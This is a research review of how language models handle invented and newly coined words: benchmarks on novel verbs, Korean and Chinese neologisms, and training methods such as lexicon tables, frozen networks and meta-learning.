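In this test, each prompt used an invented verb in four sentences that made its meaning clear. For example, a baker "blesped" a loaf in exchange for two coins, and a conveyor belt "brulmed" boxes across a warehouse. The model then chose between two constructions that the four sentences had not used, such as "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" and "Sarah brulmed her sister the document". A speaker who groups "brulm" with "pull" should avoid the second.

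With real verbs, GPT-5.4 chose the double object 37.5% of the time for verbs of giving and 15% for verbs of moving. With invented verbs, the difference shrank, to 32.5% against 20%. GPT-4o-mini kept more of the difference, going from 40% and 10% to 35% and 12.5%. The smaller open models lost most or all of it. All three models that Bonial and colleagues questioned directly correctly identified every invented verb as one of giving or of moving, so here too a model could identify a verb's class without using it to choose the construction.

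DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the double object exactly 50% of the time in all four cases. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the same letter would get the same score. These results may therefore not measure its grammar at all.

This restriction held up better than the one on "asleep", at least in the two OpenAI models. Bonial and colleagues suggest that this is because it is linked to meaning. The double object implies a recipient, but someone can pull a trailer to a place without anyone receiving it. A model can infer this from the four sentences, whereas nothing about the meaning of "asneld" explains why it should not come before "cat".

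This experiment had no human comparison, and the expected pattern comes from research on real verbs and on children's speech. GPT-5.4's remaining preference is based on five answers out of 40.

### What a model learns from sentences that never occur

Bonial and colleagues explain the difference between coercion and preemption by what the text contains. When someone writes "I drank the bottle", the text contains the clash between verb and noun, and the rest of the passage usually shows how to resolve it. But hardly anybody writes "the asleep cat", and a model trained to predict the next word gets no direct signal about what speakers could have said and didn't.

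Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested the theory of preemption by controlling the models' training data. In their example, children sometimes say "Tom laughed me", and according to the theory they stop because they keep hearing "Tom made me laugh" instead. They trained small models, with 115 million parameters, on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers.

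For each of six verbs, the researchers trained one model on data with all sentences like "made me laugh" removed, and another with an equal number of other sentences containing the verb removed, such as "He is laughing". If preemption is at work, the first model should rate "Tom laughed me" as more acceptable than the second does, because it lacks the crucial evidence against it. Instead, it rated the sentence as less acceptable, apparently because the models treated "made me laugh" as a sign that "laughed me" might also be possible. This inference is reasonable for many verbs, since people say both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil".

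Wang and colleagues found a weak effect in the expected direction when they removed the "made" construction for all verbs at once. A model trained on the complete text preferred "made Mary laugh" to "laughed Mary", so it had learned to avoid the error in some other way.

Although these models are tiny and the verbs are ordinary English verbs, the result fits GPT-5.4's behaviour. A model can learn to avoid "the asleep cat" from thousands of sentences in which "asleep" comes after the noun. It has no such evidence for a new word, so it would have to transfer the restriction from similar words, and it seems to transfer permitted uses far more readily than restrictions.

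### Real words that are too new to know

Invented words are one way to rule out pretraining exposure. Another is to use real words that came into use after a model's training data ended. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean words, found the earliest dated use of each, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. The benchmark separates three things a model might be able to do:

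- define a word with no help;
- define it after reading one sentence that uses it;
- choose it from four options to fill a gap in a sentence.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on words from before the cutoff, then on words from after it. A definition counts as correct only if it matches the reference meaning exactly.

| | Word alone | With one sentence | Choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 57.5%, 19.5% | 70.0%, 41.5% | 97.8%, 100% |
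| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9%, 25.8% | 71.9%, 51.8% | 98.3%, 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8%, 11.2% | 62.2%, 41.8% | 92.8%, 86.4% |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7%, 11.1% | 51.7%, 31.2% | 91.1%, 83.3% |
| Average of 8 open models | 11.1%, 1.1% | 31.4%, 15.3% | 76.5%, 59.8% |

The first column mainly measures what was in a model's training data. Models could define few words that appeared after their training cutoff, and most of the words they could define had meanings that can be inferred from their parts. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the most transparent new words and 1.9% of the most opaque.

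The second column comes closer to measuring learning. When a proprietary model could not define a word alone, seeing it in a single sentence let the model define it exactly 39.8% of the time for older words and 25.8% for newer ones. Counting only exact definitions understates how well the model did. On a subset of the unknown words, 37.5% of its definitions were exact, but 70.5% were at least partly right. One sentence often leaves a word's precise meaning open, so a person might not do much better.

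Choosing a word for a gap was far easier. The proprietary models got 85.9% right even on words they could not define. The wrong options included another new word formed in the same way and a near-synonym that did not fit the sentence, so elimination would not have been easy. But Kim, Jeon and Lee treat a correct choice as weaker evidence of learning than a definition. The latest models' scores are also based on very few words, with GPT-5.6 sol's 100% coming from 22.

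*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of 4,759 Chinese expressions from the internet. With no context, the best of 18 models, Kimi-K2.5, correctly defined 67.7% of them, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. Three native speakers averaged 85.6% on a sample. Unlike the Korean benchmark, it doesn't separate words by date, so the low scores combine failures on words that were new to a model with failures on words in its training data.

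A follow-up test helps to separate the two. Zhao and colleagues took the 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define and added sentences that used them. With one sentence, each model could define 37% to 50% of these. With three, the figure rose to between 53% and 67%. Much of the original failure was therefore a lack of exposure, and a short prompt made up for it. (Another language model had written the sentences with the definition in view, so they may be more helpful than what people write online.)

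Models that could define an expression could not always identify the wordplay behind it. Many Chinese internet words are puns. "River crab" sounds like the word for "harmony", and people use it to mock censorship. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained this correctly, but when asked separately for the word behind the pun, it answered "delete". The five models that Zhao and colleagues analysed failed to recover the original phrase for 24% to 54% of the puns of this kind that they had defined correctly. They often gave a phrase with a similar meaning instead. All the models answered without extended reasoning, which might have helped them check how their answer sounded.

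### Does old knowledge get in the way?

Kim, Jeon and Lee also report that a model can keep its existing analysis of how a familiar word was formed even when given a correct definition. "Gapbunssa", for example, means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. The models had to classify words like this as compounds, blends, abbreviations or something else, first from the word alone and then with its definition.

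Defining the word in the prompt raised the proprietary models' average by 10.8 points for words from after the cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for older words. With the definition, the models scored 59.3% on the new words and 57.2% on the older ones. Kim, Jeon and Lee infer that the models had already learned an analysis of the older words, which the definition did not change.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that models learn nothing from the definition of a word they already know. The more detailed figures fit this explanation equally well. Among older words, the definition added 5.3 points where the model had been unable to define the word and 0.2 points where it had defined it correctly. Models also got almost the same share of old words (34.2%) and new words (33.5%) wrong both with and without the definition, so these persistent errors are not specific to familiar words. Some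 are probably not errors of understanding, because human annotators disagreed about the same categories.

Other experiments give better evidence that old knowledge can interfere. In one condition of WinoDict, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the new definition to an existing English word instead of an invented one. PaLM's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 75.6% on the Winograd items and from 68.5% to 60.4% on the WinoGrande items. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) found a similar effect in models that accept images. When a prompt taught them an invented name for an object, they used it least if the object already had an ordinary name and most if the object itself was new.

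Interference of this kind would make a real word harder to redefine than an invented one. T5 showed the opposite pattern on COGS, where it did better with familiar words. The two patterns are compatible because COGS uses "hedgehog" in its normal sense, so what T5 had learned about the word in pretraining helped.

### The missing test

None of these studies repeats the experiment that exposed T5's weakness. That experiment needs to compare real words with invented ones, and also kinds of context in which the model has seen the word with kinds in which it hasn't. Bonial and colleagues compare real and invented words but do not vary the position in which the prompt introduces them. WinoDict gives a definition instead of an example sentence, and the Korean and Chinese benchmarks mostly test whether a model understands what a word means.

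*Dancing with Deer* (2025) comes closest to testing a change of context, with a very small test. It defined ten invented idioms in a prompt, including "to wink at Pringles", and then used them in sentences with a different structure, such as "I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." GPT-4o interpreted all ten correctly. But the idioms use familiar words, and the model only had to explain the sentences.

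Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), for instance, uses ideas from linguistics to build models that do better on compositional tasks. There seems to be no version of COGS or SCAN with new words for the large models of 2025 and 2026.

Large models are hard to test because nobody outside the companies that make them knows what they were trained on. *COGITAO* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, gives this as the reason it can't test frontier models in the way it tests models trained on its own data. For the lexical types of COGS, invented spellings largely remove the problem. A researcher could show a model some sentences with their logical forms, include "A bahufowu ate the cake" as the only example of the new noun, and ask for the logical form of "Noah saw the bahufowu". Repeating the test with "hedgehog" in place of "bahufowu",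 and with the new noun as a subject, would supply the other comparisons.

Such a test would need carefully chosen notation, because a model could understand "Noah saw the bahufowu" and still misplace an asterisk. In the invented-language tasks of *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), some models stopped following any discernible rule when the output had to depart far from normal spelling, punctuation and word boundaries. Asking the model who saw whom would avoid this problem, but the question might be too easy to distinguish between models.

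## Which training methods make models better at using new words?

Several training methods make neural networks much better at using new words. The most successful ones either store a word's translation separately from the rest of the network or train the network on so many different words that it can't rely on memorising each one. Freezing the network while it learns a new word also seems to help. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on T5 with "bahufowu" or w0, so their results are only indirect evidence about why T5 failed.

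### A separate lexicon

Lake and Baroni's networks learned that "jump" means JUMP, but also that JUMP is always the whole output. In *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, Akyürek and Andreas (2021) designed a network that handles the translation of a word separately from the structure around it. They trained it from scratch, so every word was new to it at the start.

They built on the copy mechanism, an older technique that lets a decoder copy a word from its input. Copying works for "hedgehog", which has the same form in the sentence and the logical form, but not for "blessed", which becomes "bless". They therefore added a lexicon, a table L that gives the output symbol for each input word. At each step the decoder computes a weight a for every input word, which determines how much it draws on that word, and a number g between 0 and 1:

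`P(symbol) = g × P_network(symbol) + (1 − g) × [a₁L(word 1, symbol) + a₂L(word 2, symbol) + ...]`

When g is close to 0, the decoder outputs the lexicon's translation of the most heavily weighted input word. It only has to pick the right input word, and doesn't have to learn how to output the translation in each new position.

Akyürek and Andreas filled in the table before training, using a rule. In its strictest form, the rule links a word to a symbol if the symbol appears in exactly those training examples that contain the word. In COGS, "hedgehog" appears only in "A hedgehog ate the cake", whose logical form contains both `hedgehog` and `cake`. But `cake` also appears in examples without "hedgehog", so the rule links the word only to `hedgehog`. A looser version lets several words share a symbol, as "blessed" and "bless" do.

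| Test | LSTM | LSTM with copying | LSTM with the lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS generalisation set | 51% | 66% | 82% |
| SCAN "jump" test | 0% | | 92% |
| Colors | 0% | | 79% |

Colors is an invented language with 14 training examples, in which "zup" appears only by itself, as the word for yellow. People score 81% on it.

If the network failed the structural types, as LSTMs usually do, its total of 82% on COGS means it got about 96% of the lexical items right. That equals T5-base's score with ordinary words, although the network had no pretraining. Copying alone solved most of the types in which nouns change roles, and the lexicon then mainly helped with verbs. This fits the errors of Kim and Linzen's LSTMs on "A balloon was blessed", where they nearly always got the structure right and the verb wrong. Much of the failure in these small networks evidently came from being unable to write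 the right word in a place where they had never written it.

The network didn't discover the lexicon by itself. It scored only 56% on COGS when it started with a table that gave every symbol equal weight and had to learn the entries during training. Akyürek and Andreas explain that a network can easily reach perfect accuracy on the training data without a good lexicon, so training does little to make it learn one. T5 similarly learned every exposure example perfectly but still failed on new sentences.

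A lexicon suits COGS because most of its content words correspond to a single symbol. The gains were smaller on real language. On a set of about 19,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs, the best version raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 24.2 to 25.5. On sentences with an English word that had occurred only once in training, the score rose from 17.5 to 19.6. For example, the network learned to translate "Saturn" from one sentence.

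### More verbs to learn from

*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) kept the ordinary networks and changed the training data. Besides "jump", SCAN has only three verbs of the same kind, "walk", "run" and "look", so its training data contains few examples of what such verbs have in common. Patel and colleagues added more verbs that follow the same grammar, such as "swim" and "clap", and dropped other examples so that the training set did not grow. In training, "jump" still appeared only by itself, and the test commands stayed the same.

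Both LSTMs and Transformers went from near zero to near-perfect accuracy on "jump" as the number of verbs in the training data increased. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (Zhou, Jiang and Bansal, 2023) reports the same effect for a Transformer, whose accuracy rose from 3% with the original data to 77% with twice as many verbs and 99.7% with twenty times as many. The training sets also grew as verbs were added.

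The models had no pretraining and saw "jump" once, so this does test whether they can learn a word from one example. They also succeeded when that example was a command such as "jump twice" instead of "jump" alone. With 100 other verbs in the training data, the best Transformer handled ten new verbs at once with 94.5% accuracy. But the extra verbs helped only if each appeared in several commands, and the models struggled when most appeared in just one or a few.

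The vector for "jump" also ended up closer to those of the other verbs as their number grew. This agrees with the results from BERT, where the model could use new words once their vectors lay among those of similar words. It may also partly explain why models trained from scratch do better on the lexical types of COGS than on the "jump" test, because COGS has many more nouns and verbs to learn from. When Patel and colleagues removed some of these words but kept the training set the same size, accuracy on the remaining lexical items fell.

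Another of their experiments shows that the hard part of the "jump" test is writing JUMP in longer outputs when the model has only ever written it alone. When they changed the translation of "jump" from JUMP to WALK in both training and the test, a Transformer got almost everything right, even though "jump" was as rare as before. It had little trouble reading "jump" in longer commands. In COGS, T5 had to both read and write w0.

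Zhou and colleagues offer another explanation for why extra verbs help. A network can fit its training data either by memorising whole examples or by learning rules. More varied data make memorising harder without making the rules harder to learn, and a larger dataset repeats each example less often. To test the effect of repetition, they trained a network on GeoQuery in an order that repeated the same examples more often. On one split, accuracy fell from 42% to 25%. Repetition may also matter for T5, which was trained on each exposure example about 400 times.

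Extra vocabulary helped much less on GeoQuery's human-written questions than on SCAN. It raised the GeoQuery score from 42% to 48% at best, and adding still more words reduced the gain. Unlike SCAN's "jump" test, GeoQuery requires models to handle more than new words, so extra vocabulary can remove less of the difficulty.

### Freezing the network

Patel and colleagues also tested whether a network could apply what it had learned from many verbs to a dataset with few. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs, with 200 examples each, and then trained it again on the original SCAN data. When they updated every parameter in the second stage, the network did very poorly on "jump". When they froze the encoder and decoder and updated only the embeddings and the output layer, its accuracy was nearly perfect.

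Both versions had the same first stage and the same second-stage data, so the difference must come from which parameters could change in the second stage. Patel and colleagues suggest that the frozen network only has to align the new verbs' vectors with those of the 50 old ones, because the rules for combining verbs are already in place. If every parameter can change, the network can instead fit "jump" as a special case and damage those rules.

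T5 may have failed on w0 because fine-tuning could change all of its parameters. The analogy with Patel and colleagues' Transformer isn't exact, since that model had already learned the task before they froze it, whereas T5 had never seen a logical form. Nobody appears to have tried the fairer comparison, which would be to fine-tune T5 on COGS without the exposure examples, freeze it, and then train only the new embeddings on those examples.

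### Practice at learning words

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Minnow, a method that trains a language model to get better at learning words in general. The methods above help a network learn particular words. Minnow is a form of meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small learning tasks so that it can handle a new one from a few examples.

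Each practice task, or episode, consists of five sentences that contain the same fairly rare word. A placeholder token hides the word, as in this shorter example for "ski":

- Susie learned to ___ last winter
- People ___ on tall mountains where there's lots of snow
- I saw Susie ___ fast down the snowy mountain

The model reads the sentences as one sequence and learns to predict each token from those before it. To predict the third sentence well, it has to work out from the first two how the hidden word behaves. The same placeholder stands for a different word in every episode, so the model can't store any one word's meaning in the placeholder's embedding and has to infer it from the sentences.

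Wang and colleagues trained small models, with about 100 million parameters, from scratch on two collections of text. One contains speech to young children and has 5.8 million tokens and 7,790 practice words. The other is the 10-million-word BabyLM collection, from which they took 7.8 million tokens and 15,821 practice words. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary sentences.

They then applied the method to Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, training only the embeddings of the placeholder and the token that separates the sentences. For comparison, they gave the unchanged Llama the same sentences as a list, with "dax" in place of the hidden word.

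In the first test, the model gets four example sentences for each of four hidden words and has to match another sentence to the right word. It chooses the word whose examples make that sentence most probable. In the second test, which Kim and Smolensky designed for BERT, a model has to distinguish between new words that belong to different grammatical categories.

| Test | Chance | Small model, Minnow from scratch | Llama-3 8B with "dax" | Llama-3 8B with Minnow |
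|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words, speech to children | 25% | 72% | 71% | 79% |
| Matching words, BabyLM | 25% | 77% | 78% | 87% |
| Grammatical category | 50% | 77% | 64% | 83% |

On the matching test, the small models did about as well as Llama, which had learned from far more text. But a model can get some of the test right without learning the new word, because sentences with the same word tend to be about similar things. When the researchers deleted the new word from every sentence, Llama still got 58% and 70% right.

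The category test is better evidence, since its sentences are unrelated in topic. It is also closer to COGS because the word has to work in a new sentence of a different kind. Minnow raised Llama's accuracy on all six pairs of categories, and its average of 83% is slightly above BERT's 79%. BERT had to train each new word's vector on its sentence dozens of times, whereas Llama with Minnow read the sentence once. (The small model in the last row didn't know many of the other words in these sentences, which may have made the task easier for it.)

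Wang and colleagues also asked the models to write a new sentence with the hidden word, and used GPT-4o to choose the better of two sentences. For words from the BabyLM text, GPT-4o preferred the Minnow version of Llama 52% of the time and the original 32%, and the rest were ties. When the hidden word was "bubbled" and the examples were about cauldrons and streams, the Minnow model wrote about a boy who looked into a pot and saw that it "___ and boiled away", while the original Llama used the word as a noun.

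The results were less consistent for 33 invented concepts that each mix two real things, such as a cello and a bagpipe. The Minnow version won by 55% to 42% when it started from the basic Llama, but lost by 36% to 52% when it started from the version trained to follow instructions. These are the only concepts in the tests that Llama can't have known already. The hidden words in the other tests are real, so Llama may recognise them from context, such as "Hittites" in sentences about ancient Turkey. The small models don't have this problem, because the test words were left out of their training data.

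The Minnow models' definitions usually captured the general meaning but missed details. Given one sentence about an antique watch that disappoints its seller, a model defined "swiz" as something that isn't genuine. The correct definition is a deception or trick.

Training only a few vectors produced the gains in Llama, so the network must already have had most of what it needs to use a new word. This supports the explanation that a word's representation matters, since the placeholder was a clearer sign than "dax" that Llama should learn the word from its context. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the spelling "dax" might also mislead Llama and make Minnow look better by comparison. The small models' results suggest that a model can learn to pick up a word from a few sentences after training on a modest amount of text, if that training specifically rewards the skill.

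Minnow uses the same token for every new word, so the model can't handle a sentence with two different new words. This limits Minnow as a replacement for w0.

### New words as instructions

A new word with its own embedding can also work well in a large model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, John Hewitt and three colleagues at Google DeepMind added words to Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They froze the network and trained only the new words' vectors. For each word, the training examples were questions ending with "Give me a ___ answer", paired with answers of one kind, such as single sentences or flattery.

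On average, seven new words each closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. The word for single-sentence answers reduced Gemma's average answer from 43 sentences to about one. A word for long answers had the weakest effect, closing 36% of the gap.

Most tests of these new words used the exact phrase from training. To see whether the words worked in other phrases, Hewitt and colleagues varied the wording for five of them. They also trained versions on 16 different phrasings, for about ten times as many steps, and in one case discouraged the new vector from growing much longer than usual. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

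| Request | Trained on one phrasing | Trained on 16 phrasings | 16 phrasings and shorter vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Other phrasings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| "Not" with the new word | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two new words together | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two new words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

A word trained in one phrase lost about a quarter of its effect in other phrases, and training it in varied contexts removed that loss. This resembles Patel and colleagues' result, except that here the variety is in the contexts of the new word itself. Combining two words remained harder.

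The vectors for the new words also carried some meaning outside requests for answers. Gemma had never trained on a description of its word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for synonyms of that word, it listed "lack", which seemed unrelated. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from 43 sentences to 16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter answers.

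With ten examples of a new word in the prompt, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap for the same five words, compared with 101% for a trained vector. This comparison favours the vector, which was trained on 2,100 examples. But Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap from the same kind of prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86%, which suggests that much of Gemma's difficulty was with learning from the prompt, something larger models do better.

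### Why did new embeddings fail in T5?

T5 and Gemma both received tokens that pretraining had never touched, yet only Gemma could use them well. Their situations differ in several ways:

- Gemma had 2,100 examples of each word, and T5 had one sentence that it saw repeatedly.
- Gemma only had to read the new word, while T5 also had to write it in the logical form.
- Gemma's new vector started as a copy of an ordinary word's vector, such as that of "single", and T5's did not.
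- Gemma's network was frozen, and T5's was not.

Llama succeeded with Minnow even though the placeholder started at the average of all vectors, which had produced some of T5's worst scores, and the model had to write the placeholder in new sentences as well as read it. Neither condition is therefore enough to cause failure. But Llama had only one placeholder to learn, whereas T5 might have confused each of its placeholders with 20 others.

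Having only one sentence doesn't guarantee failure either, because BERT could learn a new word's category from one. BERT's network was frozen too, and Patel and colleagues got success or failure from the same data depending on whether they froze the network. Freezing therefore has the best evidence of the four differences, though all of it comes from other models and tasks.

A frozen network also has limits, as seen with the invented verb BLORK. But COGS nouns like "hedgehog" behave like other nouns, so freezing shouldn't stop T5 from learning w0.

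### Logic with invented words

*Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán et al., 2025) tested a method similar to Minnow on logical reasoning. The model is given a conclusion and about 30 statements, such as "All wugs are blumps", and must find the smallest set of statements that proves the conclusion. For example, proving "All wugs are daxes" might require "All wugs are blumps" and "All blumps are daxes".

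The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model. In the meta-learning version, each training problem came with three solved examples of the same kind of inference. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same problems one at a time. Both versions used invented words, which the researchers repeatedly assigned to the statements at random so that no word had a fixed meaning. They then tested the models with invented words from a different generator and with symbols such as "X2435".

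| Words in the test problems | 1.5B, ordinary | 1.5B, meta-learning | 7B, ordinary | 7B, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words from training | 85.6% | 93.1% | 95.8% | 98.1% |
| New invented words | 83.3% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Symbols | 38.5% | 74.2% | 57.8% | 86.9% |

New invented words made almost no difference to the meta-learning models and little to the others. The training probably explains why this result is much better than T5's. A model that has seen "wug" in many unrelated roles can't solve the problems by knowing anything about "wug", so it has to rely on the form of the statements. The task is also easier in one way, because the model only has to repeat statements from the prompt and the new word always stays a noun, so it doesn't test whether models can use new words in new grammatical positions.

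Symbols caused much larger losses: 11 to 19 points for the meta-learning models and 38 to 47 for the others. So the models had not learned a rule that works for any string, and they fail Kim and colleagues' strictest standard, as T5 did. One possible reason for these losses is that "X2435" and "X2453" are easier to confuse than two invented words.

Some of the advantage of meta-learning on symbols comes from the solved examples in the test prompt. When Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the same examples to the 7B model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on symbols rose from 58% to 74%, still 13 points below the meta-learning model.

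### Rewarding the whole answer

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each token of the correct answer. Fu and Liu suspected that this encourages models to reproduce common fragments of the training answers, since a wrong logical form may contain mostly correct tokens. So they added reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for good ones.

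For each training sentence, the model writes eight answers. In the simplest version, an answer gets 1 point if it is completely correct and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each reward with the others for the same sentence:

`advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards`

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A second version also gives partial credit for including the right words and for having the right structure.

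On COGS, the simple reward raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 81.1% to 83.9% and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 82.1% to 83.2%. The gains were similar on SCAN's "turn left" test, at 2.5 points and 1 point. They were larger on a SCAN test with longer answers than in training, where Llama rose from 12% to 18%, or to 23% with partial credit. (The paper lists only 3,000 test items for COGS, so its scores may come from a sample of the generalisation set.)

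Of the methods here, this one provides the least evidence about new words. Fu and Liu define their task as combining known parts in new ways, require every part to appear in the training data, and use the original COGS words.

Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers that they could already produce. On the SCAN test with longer answers, Llama with ordinary fine-tuning was right 11% of the time with one try and 24% of the time when only one of ten tries had to be right. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, it was right 24% of the time with one try, and allowing ten tries barely raised that figure. Checking several answers from T5 in the same way would show whether it sometimes produces the correct logical form for "Noah saw the bahufowu" but gives a wrong one a higher probability.
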